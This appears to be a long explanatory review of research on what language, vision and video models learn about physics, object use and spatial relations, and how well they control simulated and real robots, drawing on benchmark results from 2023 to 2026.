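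The scores rose as the share of text that involved reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, increased to 75%. Text describing the visible world also helped, but a small amount was enough. This may be because the pictures supply the same information later, while they are unlikely to teach a model to work through a problem in steps.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three vision encoders. More reasoning text improved visual reasoning in much the same way with all three, but the results for perception, such as reading a label or noticing a small object, varied from one encoder to another. Removing the training questions about perception hurt perception far more than removing the ones about reasoning hurt reasoning, but the comparison is uneven because there were 1.8 million perception examples to remove and only 0.6 million reasoning examples.

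The differences between text mixes were small. In a search over 24 mixes, the average score ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the best mix had 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The researchers used one fixed random seed, so the study doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs of the same model. Some neighbouring mixes differed by 0.9 points with no obvious pattern, so a gap of half a point means little. The broad trend is more believable because it also appeared in a larger experiment. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, and the one given more code and mathematics scored 38.6% on the visual questions, against 37.3% for the other.

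Higher scores may also partly reflect better guessing, since, according to the study, models can answer some visual questions from the wording alone. When asked for explanations, a model that had learned only from text about code gave logically sound ones 9.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a model with no such text.

### Whether text and pictures lead to the same representation

Attaching a vision encoder to a language model with so little extra training would be easier if the two networks already represented the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that they do, and that they become more alike as they improve. The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues treat pictures and sentences as two kinds of shadow of the same world, and expect networks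 that learn from either one to converge on the same statistical model of it.

Their argument uses a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If cups and saucers occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4. Huh and colleagues show that certain networks, if they learn well enough, represent things with vectors whose similarity equals their PMI plus a constant. If each event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events shared a picture or a sentence, the pictures of two events would occur together as often as the sentences about them. Such a network would then learn the same similarities from either pictures or sentences.

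Real text does not meet this condition. One sentence can fit thousands of pictures, and because of reporting bias, how often things appear together in writing differs from how often they occur together in the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask whether language can describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They suggest that how closely two networks can agree is limited by the information their data have in common.

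To measure the agreement, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that match:

score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

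Here k, the number of neighbours, is 10. If the two networks agree on two of the ten neighbours of a picture of a cup, that picture scores 0.2. Better language models generally scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the agreement is more than chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the networks.

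### What the networks share

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this agreement depends on having few pictures to choose from. In a collection of 1,024, a picture of a car may have only a handful of other cars to match, so the vision network and the language model both pick them. With millions of pictures, the vision network can find a car at the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so their choices no longer match even though both are sensible.

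For one pair of vision and language networks, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Larger collections make any agreement harder, but two vision networks or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same kind of test. When the neighbours were instead the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew. The vision and language networks therefore sort items into similar broad groups, such as cars, but arrange the items within each group differently.

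The gap could arise because short captions leave out details such as the angle of the car. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words written by Gemini. Agreement between text and vision networks rose at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision networks. They conclude that text and vision networks organise fine detail differently. I find this only partly convincing, because a longer caption may just add more of the kinds of detail that writers usually mention. The test would be stronger if the captions had to include details such as angles and distances.

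How similar two networks appear also depends on how they are compared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures give wide networks a positive score even when they are unrelated. Deep networks can also score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and any of them could score high by chance.

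To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed about near neighbours. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which things are close to each other.

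That conclusion is also in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction for the best-matching layer could itself have removed the overall convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations between things match across the whole structure, but that the agreement weakens when distances must match too. Koepke and colleagues add that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is already a coarse test, so the "local" agreement may also be agreement about broad categories.

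*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides newer evidence for the hypothesis, based on what the representations do. For each word, it uses the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly lines up the vectors from language models with those from vision models. The researchers also took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the part of a multimodal model's activity that represents one region of a picture. The multimodal model then named a different object in that region. This is better evidence than a similarity score because adding the vector changed the model's answer. But the multimodal model had already learned to connect pictures with words, so the result doesn't show that vision alone would lead to the same structure.

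Even learning to act can produce some of this structure. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to follow 108 short instructions, such as going to a red ball. The agent's representations of the instructions matched those of several language models fairly well, scoring 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1. But the instructions differed only in the action, the object and its colour, so this agreement is also about broad categories.

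### Learning physics from video

A photograph of a cup in mid-air does not show whether the cup is falling, so pictures can leave out some of the same things as text. Video shows what happens next. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network could learn everyday physics from video alone. The network, V-JEPA, learned from videos with parts hidden. An encoder turned the visible parts into vectors, and a second network predicted the vectors for the hidden parts. Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the network ignore irrelevant details.

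The researchers then used violation of expectation, the method psychologists use with infants. V-JEPA processed the start of a video and predicted the rest, and the researchers used its prediction error to measure surprise. In each pair of videos, one showed something impossible, such as a ball that rolled behind a screen and never came out. V-JEPA's error was larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each test.

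Two multimodal language models of the time, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. The comparison was not quite equal, because they had to identify the impossible video in words, while V-JEPA only had to make a larger prediction error on it. A multimodal model could have represented the violation without using it in its answer. VideoMAEv2, whose test was more like V-JEPA's, also learned from video but predicted pixels, and it did little better than the language models. Training on video therefore did not guarantee success, and what the network had to predict seems to have mattered.

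A version of V-JEPA that learned from only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, still scored above 70% on every property the researchers considered. Garrido and colleagues take this as evidence that a network does not need built-in core knowledge to learn intuitive physics. The result doesn't show how infants come to understand physics, since a network can learn something that a chick or a baby has from birth.

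V-JEPA did well on tests of whether hidden objects continue to exist, but on GRASP it was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting when solid objects passed through each other or collided unrealistically. The drawbridge experiment tested infants on the principle that solid objects don't pass through each other. A text-only model can easily state this principle, so in this case the video-trained network lacked something that is easy to learn from text.

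### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. In many of them, the camera moves away from an object and back. The scenes come in sets of four, and the same movement is possible in one setting but impossible in another. For example, a ball can keep rolling straight on a clear path, but not if a brick is in the way. A network therefore cannot succeed just by scoring one kind of movement as more surprising.

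| Tested | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's large advantage over the multimodal models on IntPhys almost vanished on IntPhys 2. Its success on the easier test is still evidence that it had learned something about objects, but that knowledge did not transfer to realistic scenes with a moving camera. The multimodal models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

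Prediction error might be a poor measure of what a network has learned, just as looking time might be for infants. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. A ball can stop there only if the platform is solid, but in both cases V-JEPA 2 made larger errors on average when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. Its errors depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether the movement was possible. Critics had raised a similar objection to the drawbridge experiment on infants.

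In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) tested whether a V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by young children made larger prediction errors at the place where something impossible happened. In 28.7% of 150 pairs, the errors at that place and across the whole picture led to different verdicts. In 19 pairs, the model was right only when the researchers measured error across the whole picture, which suggests that it was right for the wrong reason.

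A network could still represent the violation without making larger errors. Hristov and colleagues trained a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's internal activity to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2, and it was right about 58% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% for a range of video networks, including some that generate video. The information could be present in a form these probes can't read, as it was at first in Othello-GPT. But these results give little reason to think the networks understood the videos and the surprise measure missed it.

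### Hidden objects and block towers

Researchers have also given multimodal language models tests based on child development. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked 230 models 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities that range from knowing that a hidden object still exists to working out how a mechanism moves. People did well on all 12. The models did worse on the abilities that children develop first than on later ones, and greater model size improved performance on these early abilities less, or not at all.

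Reporting bias could explain part of this pattern, but the models had also been trained on many pictures, so the pictures had not made up for what text leaves out. The researchers also changed the detail in a picture that determined the right answer, and found that larger models relied on shortcuts rather than progressing towards real understanding.

*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested whether five models could judge if towers of two to four wooden blocks were stable. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance. Claude 3 did too, but not by a statistically significant margin. Both could usually name the blocks' colours from top to bottom, so they could see the towers well enough to describe them. People were right only about 66% of the time, so it is hard to show a large human advantage with this test.

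Both studies found that adding pictures to a language model did not automatically give it a young child's knowledge of objects, but the models they tested are too old to show whether that is still true.

### How much a child sees

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA, argues that text contains too little data for a machine to learn how the world works. In 2024 he compared the text used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen:

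text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The nerve fibres run from the two eyes to the brain. By this estimate, in four years the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the language model.

In response to the usual objection that most of these bytes repeat each other, LeCun argues that repetition is useful, because a network can only learn to predict missing parts of a scene if the other parts contain clues about them. A child who looks at a cup on a table for one minute receives about 1.2 billion bytes, though a short sentence saying that the cup stayed where it was could report nearly everything that happened. But the child also gets evidence that cups stay put, which few people would bother to write down.

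Both points seem right to me, and together they mean that we can't determine how much images and video add by counting bytes. Their value depends on how much new information they contain that the learner can use. People born blind learn that cups fall and break without any visual data.

An experiment with video from children's head cameras gives LeCun's argument little direct support. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of recordings from three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the score expected from random guessing. V-JEPA 2, a larger model trained on about 3,700 times as much video, scored 52% in the same study. Bordes and colleagues had reported 57.5% for V-JEPA 2, but they gave each model's best result from many settings.

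These results do not refute LeCun, because 472 hours is about 3% of the 16,000 in his estimate, and the larger collection was mostly internet video rather than video from a child's point of view. But they do suggest that more video is not enough for networks of this kind. Su and colleagues think the missing part may be the child's own movement. For example, a head camera records a cup starting to slide, but not the child's knowledge that she pushed it first.

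## Physical reasoning and tool choice in written problems

Someone who needs to draw a circle and has only a ruler, a teapot and a stove can trace around the bottom of the teapot. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) used problems like this in *Imitation versus Innovation* to test whether children, adults and language models could find a new use for a familiar object.

Each problem offered three objects. The first was associated with the usual tool but unsuitable for the job, like a ruler when the usual tool is a compass. The second looked nothing like the usual tool but had the right physical properties, and the third was irrelevant. In another problem, the goal was to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, and the choices were a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. In the innovation condition, participants had to choose the object that would solve the problem, and in the imitation condition,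 the one that went best with the usual tool. The researchers asked people to choose a tool because earlier experiments with hooks had shown that young children find it hard to make one.

The study tested 42 children between three and seven years old and 30 adults. The table also gives results for two OpenAI models.

| | Goes best with the usual tool | New use |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
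| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 58.9% |

The models' scores on new uses ranged from about 8% to 76%. Guessing would give 33%, so the weakest model must have favored wrong answers, such as the coffee lid. The models were good at judging which objects belong together, and this lowered their scores in the innovation condition.

### Models as cultural technologies

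Yiu and her co-authors see a language model as a cultural technology, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, which gives people access to what others have already worked out. They think it is a mistake to treat the model as an individual and ask how intelligent it is. People can learn from a library how to set a broken bone without asking whether the library understands bones.

Their view depends on a distinction between transmission and truth-seeking. Transmission is passing on an idea, whether or not it is correct. Truth-seeking is forming an idea about the world, using it to predict or do something, and changing it if things turn out differently. A student's correct exam answer could come from either. On this view, training on text is a very powerful form of transmission, so a model's abilities show how much a learner can get from transmission alone.

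A second set of experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects are placed on it. Some versions respond to single objects and others need a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying objects on the machine. The researchers then described the children's trials to several language models, which had difficulty with questions such as whether the red object was a blicket. Because the models had the evidence the children's actions produced, this failure shows a problem with drawing conclusions from evidence more than a lack of contact with the world.

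The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* quotes Yiu as saying that the models "can summarize conventional wisdom" but cannot expand or improve on it as a child can. Yiu was judging the models of 2023. Their failures were weaker evidence for the cultural-technology view than successes would have been against it, because a better model might have learned more from the same text. Training by reward also makes the contrast with children less sharp, though that training seldom includes physical tests, such as whether a plant pot protects someone's hand from hot coffee.

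### Newer models and new problems

A newer model could do well on Yiu's problems by remembering the answers, because they have been public since 2023. So Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems and made them harder by offering two associated objects instead of one. For carrying water without a glass, for example, the choices included a plate, a fork and the correct answer, a swimming cap.

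In their second experiment, 296 people in the United Kingdom each did one of three versions. One offered four objects in words, one offered nine, and one showed four objects in pictures. The researchers also asked some models to evaluate every option before choosing.

| | Four objects | Nine objects | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
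| GPT-4o, evaluating every option | 86.0% | – | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, evaluating every option | 81.0% | – | 59.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | – |
| Guessing | 25% | 11% | 25% |

When four objects were presented in words and GPT-4o evaluated every option, its score did not differ significantly from people's. Gjerde and colleagues also point out that the gap between children and GPT-4 in Yiu's study (9.3 points) was smaller than the gap between adults and children (10.5 points), though nobody took the gap between adults and children to mean that children can't innovate.

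The models' explanations help show what improved. GPT-3.5 chose the swimming cap only 10% of the time. It wrote that the cap could not hold water in because it was designed to keep water out, although the same property does both. GPT-4o chose the cap every time, often explaining that it could be turned upside down to form a pouch. On a problem about sweeping a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, while GPT-4o always chose it because the hair could work like bristles. GPT-3.5's explanations usually mentioned the right properties but did not apply them outside the object's normal use.

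GPT-4o had learned from images as well as text, so its success doesn't show that text is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when the same objects were named than when they were pictured, so its lower score on the picture version doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge. Some older evidence comes from GPT-3, a text-only model. In a 2022 study that Gjerde and colleagues describe, it treated drying one's feet with glasses as more surprising than drying them with a shirt, though it was less sensitive to the difference than people were.

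### Unusual solutions

In PIQA, a test from 2020, a model reads an everyday goal and chooses between two ways of achieving it. Many of the questions resemble household advice that may have appeared in the model's training text. MacGyver, a later test named after a television hero who improvises tools, is meant to avoid this by requiring unusual solutions. One problem is how to get debris from the bottom of a deep pool using a short skimmer, a broken foam noodle, leaking goggles and long tongs. The test is designed to work against functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in terms of its normal use.

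Open-ended answers like these are hard to score. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) had one model answer 100 MacGyver problems and another rate the answers. Telling the first model to list each tool's parts and properties before answering barely changed the ratings. For example, its score for how well the solutions fitted the objects' physical properties rose from 3.44 to 3.54 out of 5.

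Each problem in CreativityBench has a single correct answer. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to break 3,816 household objects into about 26,000 parts and list what each part could be used for. The tip of a key, for instance, is hard and sharp enough to open a sealed box. GPT-5.2 then started from a possible use and wrote a story in which somebody needed it. The models being tested got the story and a description of every object in the scene, and had to name the right object and part.

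| Model | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Average of all ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |

Each scene had between 4 and 13 objects, with about seven parts per object on average, so random guessing would pick the right object roughly 14% of the time and the right part roughly 2% of the time. The models did clearly better than that, but they often chose a suitable object without identifying the part that made it suitable. They did worst on rare uses, which people are also least likely to write about.

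The text-only models Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 found the intended part more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. This may not be good evidence for learning from text, because the intended answers may not be the only good ones. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, the model that rated the answers gave its plans 4.3 out of 5 for feasibility, almost the same as the 4.4 they got when it chose the intended part. GPT-5.2 may often have found a different solution that would have worked. The rating model picked the intended solution in more than 95% of comparisons, but it had received notes explaining why that solution was better.

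GPT-5.2 found only 18% of the answers when it took the test, even though it had produced them itself. Some of the answers may have been arbitrary. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 could list the uses of a key's tip when asked about that part, but did not produce them when given a problem about a sealed box. This would be another case of a model having knowledge that it does not use unprompted.

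Qian and colleagues also tried a version in which the models had to ask for object descriptions one at a time. Scores fell for all eight models tested this way. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 8% on the same sample of problems, and it answered after fewer than three turns on average. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had asked about the right object only about 8% of the time. GPT-5.2 usually answered before it had asked about most of the objects, unlike the four-year-olds with the blicket detector, who kept trying things until they knew how it worked.

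CreativityBench is evidence that models find choosing an object easier than choosing a part. It is weaker evidence of how far the models of late 2026 fall short of people, because the models it tested are no longer the leading ones and its main results include no scores for people.

### Comparing two almost identical situations

A test called Elements of World Knowledge, or EWoK, covers a wider range of knowledge and doesn't require a model to write an explanation. It uses pairs of contexts and pairs of targets, which are sentences that fit one context better than the other. A typical pair of contexts might be:

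- The cup is in front of Ana. Ana turns left.
- The cup is in front of Ana. Ana turns right.

The targets would be "The cup is to Ana's right", which fits the first context, and "The cup is to Ana's left", which fits the second. The test compares how probable each target is after each context. These invented probabilities illustrate the comparison.

| | "to Ana's right" | "to Ana's left" |
|---|---|---|
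| After Ana turns left | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| After Ana turns right | 0.012 | 0.045 |

This model gives "left" a higher probability in both contexts, perhaps because writers mention things on the left more often. But "right" becomes more probable when Ana turns left, and "left" becomes more probable when she turns right, so its predictions reflect the turn. Comparing the same target across two contexts reduces the effect of reporting bias, because the target's overall frequency in writing is the same for both.

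The example tests whether a model has learned how turning changes the position of things relative to a person. It doesn't test whether the model has learned which side is the left, because a model trained on books from a mirror-image universe would do equally well.

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, 2025) reports results for 20 models, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on 4,374 such items in 11 areas of knowledge. All the models did worse than people. They did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations.

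We would expect this order if the models' knowledge came mainly from text. People often write about who helped, annoyed or trusted whom, but rarely mention where a cup is after someone turns around. The order could also have other causes. Working out the effect of a turn takes an extra step of reasoning, and a model that must assign a probability to a sentence immediately cannot write that step down. The results also cover only open-weight models, so the ranking of the areas is more useful than the scores for judging newer models' knowledge.

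### What a correct written answer proves

A model can solve a written physical problem by remembering the solution, using cues in the question's wording, applying a rule in words, or predicting what would happen.

Once a problem has been published, it is hard to rule out that a model is answering from memory. When Yiu and her co-authors tested models on the blicket detector, some cited the researchers' earlier papers as the source of their answers. Gjerde and colleagues avoided this by writing new problems, but people often write about improvised tools, so the models had already encountered the general idea of using an object in an unfamiliar way.

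A multiple-choice question can also contain clues to its answer. In Gjerde and colleagues' problems, the objects most closely associated with the usual tool were always wrong. A model that had learned to avoid them and guess among the rest would score 50% with four objects and 20% with nine, where four irrelevant objects would remain alongside the correct one. GPT-4o scored 81% and 71%, so this shortcut cannot explain its results. CreativityBench provides a different kind of clue by listing each part's material and shape, so a model doesn't have to know that a key is hard. The models also did better when the other objects in the scene had similar uses to the correct one, which may have made it clearer what to look for.

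Changing one detail of a problem can reveal when an answer relies on memory or verbal cues. Suppose the teapot's base is 12 centimetres across and the ruler is 30 centimetres long.

| Circle needed | Teapot | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cm across | Trace around the base | Possible, but awkward |
| 40 cm across | Too small | Hold one end still and swing the pencil around at the 20 cm mark |

For the larger circle, the best answer changes from the teapot to the ruler. A model that has learned that people trace round objects will choose the teapot both times, and so will a model that rejects objects associated with a compass. The tests of animals with altered traps worked in much the same way.

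A model could still get both answers right by applying rules in words. A traced circle is as wide as the object, and a pencil kept at a distance r from a fixed point draws a circle 2r across:

2 × 20 cm = 40 cm

That is real knowledge about circles, and someone who needs to draw one may not care whether the model pictured the ruler moving. Many people also solve such problems this way. When Gjerde and colleagues asked participants in their first experiment how they had chosen, 65% said they visualised the situation, 23% said they reasoned about the objects' properties, and 12% said they relied on intuition.

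The difference matters when something happens that the rule doesn't mention. If the ruler slides one centimetre along its length when the circle is half drawn, the second half will have a different centre, and the line will end one centimetre inside or outside its starting point. A model could work this out with geometry too. If it could also say what would happen if the pencil was blunt or the paper moved, it would be predicting the outcome in any useful sense, whatever method it used. One correct choice of tool doesn't show that a model can do this.

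Rules in words can also lead to the wrong answer. One of Gjerde and colleagues' problems was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, and the correct choice was a ruler. About 80% of people got it right, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did very poorly, even when they evaluated every option. They rejected the ruler as not sharp enough to cut things and usually chose a peeler. But whether an edge cuts depends on the pressure it exerts (force divided by contact area) and on how soft the other object is, so a thin edge that can't cut wood can still go through a cucumber.

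Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this is hard to learn without handling such objects. It may also be something people could easily write down but rarely do. One test would be to give a text-only model measurements of how much force different foods withstand, then ask about a new food and a new edge. If it succeeded, the earlier models had lacked information that text can carry. Even after the model chose the ruler, a person or robot would still have to press it down while keeping the cucumber from rolling away.

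## Language models in control of bodies

Researchers can connect a language model to a simulated or real body to test whether it can carry out a physical task, not only answer questions about it. The model receives camera images or sensor readings, sends commands, and must respond to the results.

### Tasks from animal psychology

An early test of this kind used Animal-AI, a simulated arena with tasks based on laboratory studies of animals. The player is a ball one unit wide in an arena 40 units across, and it has to reach green and yellow spheres that represent food. The tasks have ten levels. The first only requires going to the food, the eighth involves hidden food, and the tenth requires tools. *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 of these tasks, four from each level.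 In an earlier study, 59 children between six and ten years old had done the same 40 tasks.

The models passed some of the tasks in the first two levels, but their scores on the later levels were close to zero. The children did much better overall. Showing the models a solved example beforehand made no notable difference.

The controls explain some of this gap. The models could move forwards or backwards and turn, but only in steps of 6 degrees, so the best available direction could be 3 degrees off. Over 20 units, that leads to an error of

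20 × tan 3° ≈ 1 unit

which is the player's own width. The models often just missed the food and had to turn around and try again. They got a new picture only after finishing a set of commands, so a model that turned halfway round could swing past the food without seeing it. They also had at most 30 sets of commands per task and started each task afresh, while the children could adjust their movements continuously and learn from one task to the next. The study is now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2024, it could not show how much of the models' failure came from poor physical common sense and how much from clumsy controls.

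### Four ways to control a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic later made the controls part of the experiment in *Claude plays robotics* (2026). They tested twelve models on bodies that included a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid with 29 joints.

In direct control, the model chooses every small movement. For a legged robot, this means setting the forces at the joints. For the arm, it meant specifying how the hand should move and turn and whether to close the gripper.

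The model can also write a controller, which is a program that turns sensor readings into movements. A textbook controller for balancing an upright pendulum pushes back against both its lean and its speed:

force = −k₁ × angle − k₂ × speed of rotation

The model only has to write a line like this and choose the two constants. A computer then runs it many times a second.

Third, the model can train a new network by trial and error, deciding what to reward. Finally, it can give simple commands such as "forward" to a pretrained policy, a separate network that has already learned to turn them into movements of the robot's joints.

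| Control method | What the model supplies | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Every movement | Arm completed 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Writing a controller | A program | Four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Training a policy | Rewards and a training plan | Humanoid never stood up |
| Directing a pretrained policy | Simple steering commands | Best model scored 54 out of 100 on navigation with the four-legged robot |

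No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor by any of the first three methods. The researchers paused the simulation of the legged robots while a model generated its next command, so slowness did not cause these failures. Real-time control would need about 83 commands a second, but a model took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow.

When a language model works with a pretrained policy, good results may come mostly from the policy. Berman and colleagues paired language models with MolmoAct, a pretrained vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera pictures and an instruction into arm movements. The language models could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. They completed far more tasks this way than by controlling the arm directly, but on familiar tasks every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language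 models overruled it when it was right. A language model did help on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, where Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

Some failures occurred because the models could not locate objects precisely. The researchers gave them a cursor they could move over the camera picture to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Another aid, a mark in the centre of the camera view, misled Claude Opus 4.6 when it was steering a real four-legged robot. The model noticed a small trash can to the left of the mark and concluded that the way was clear. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

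### Sitting down without having to balance

When a robot falls over, the cause may be poor balance rather than a bad plan. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by handling balance for the language model. Every half second, the model chose a simple action such as walking, turning or sitting, and a separate network converted it into natural human movement. The simulated body could still bump into walls and knock things over, but bad motor control couldn't make it fall.

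The test had 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses. The model had to find an object and go to it, and in 597 of the episodes it also had to sit on the object. To succeed at each stage, the model had to do the right thing and recognise that it had done so.

| Model | Found the object | Reached it | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
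| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude-4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

Once the object was in view, the best model reported seeing it nearly as often as it should have. The models had more trouble telling whether they had arrived, which way their body was facing and whether they had hit something. Siyao and colleagues call the missing ability embodied self-awareness.

That name may put too much of the blame on the models. They had a camera picture and a written record of recent steps, but nothing like the feeling of a seat against the back of the legs. A person who could not feel their body would also find it hard to sit on a sofa behind them. Even the models' low scores depended on the written record and on a second prompt that checked each action for mistakes. In a smaller set of episodes, Gemma's success at sitting fell from 18.9% to zero when the researchers removed either one.

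### GPT-6 Astra and the humanoid test

For several years, language models mostly planned what a robot should do and left the movement to other software. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces this approach to SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model divided a chore into steps such as "obtain a rag". In 2023, Google created RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). RT-2 started as a model that could already process images, and Google trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output the movements itself.

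OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and users soon found that it could choose a robot gripper's exact positions without a lower-level control policy. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge, and by the fifth attempt the painting was good.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares Astra with specialised robot policies on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. GPT-5.5 had succeeded less than 1% of the time. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the specialised policies.

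| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

The open tasks have no demonstrations of their own. Astra's large lead on these tasks suggests that it used general knowledge the specialised policy lacked. The specialised policy was better at precise movements, which are difficult to describe in words.

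On another set of simulated tasks, LIBERO-Plus, Astra succeeded 83.5% of the time, according to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026). The best model Berman and colleagues had tested with direct control succeeded 5.5% of the time on the related LIBERO tasks. The tasks and set-ups differed, but a gap this large probably reflects real progress.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) extended the comparison to a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled the robot through a coding agent, which let them write and run programs. For each of ten tasks, a model first had five practice episodes in different scenes. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice.

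Astra's updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they never put any laundry in the washing machine.

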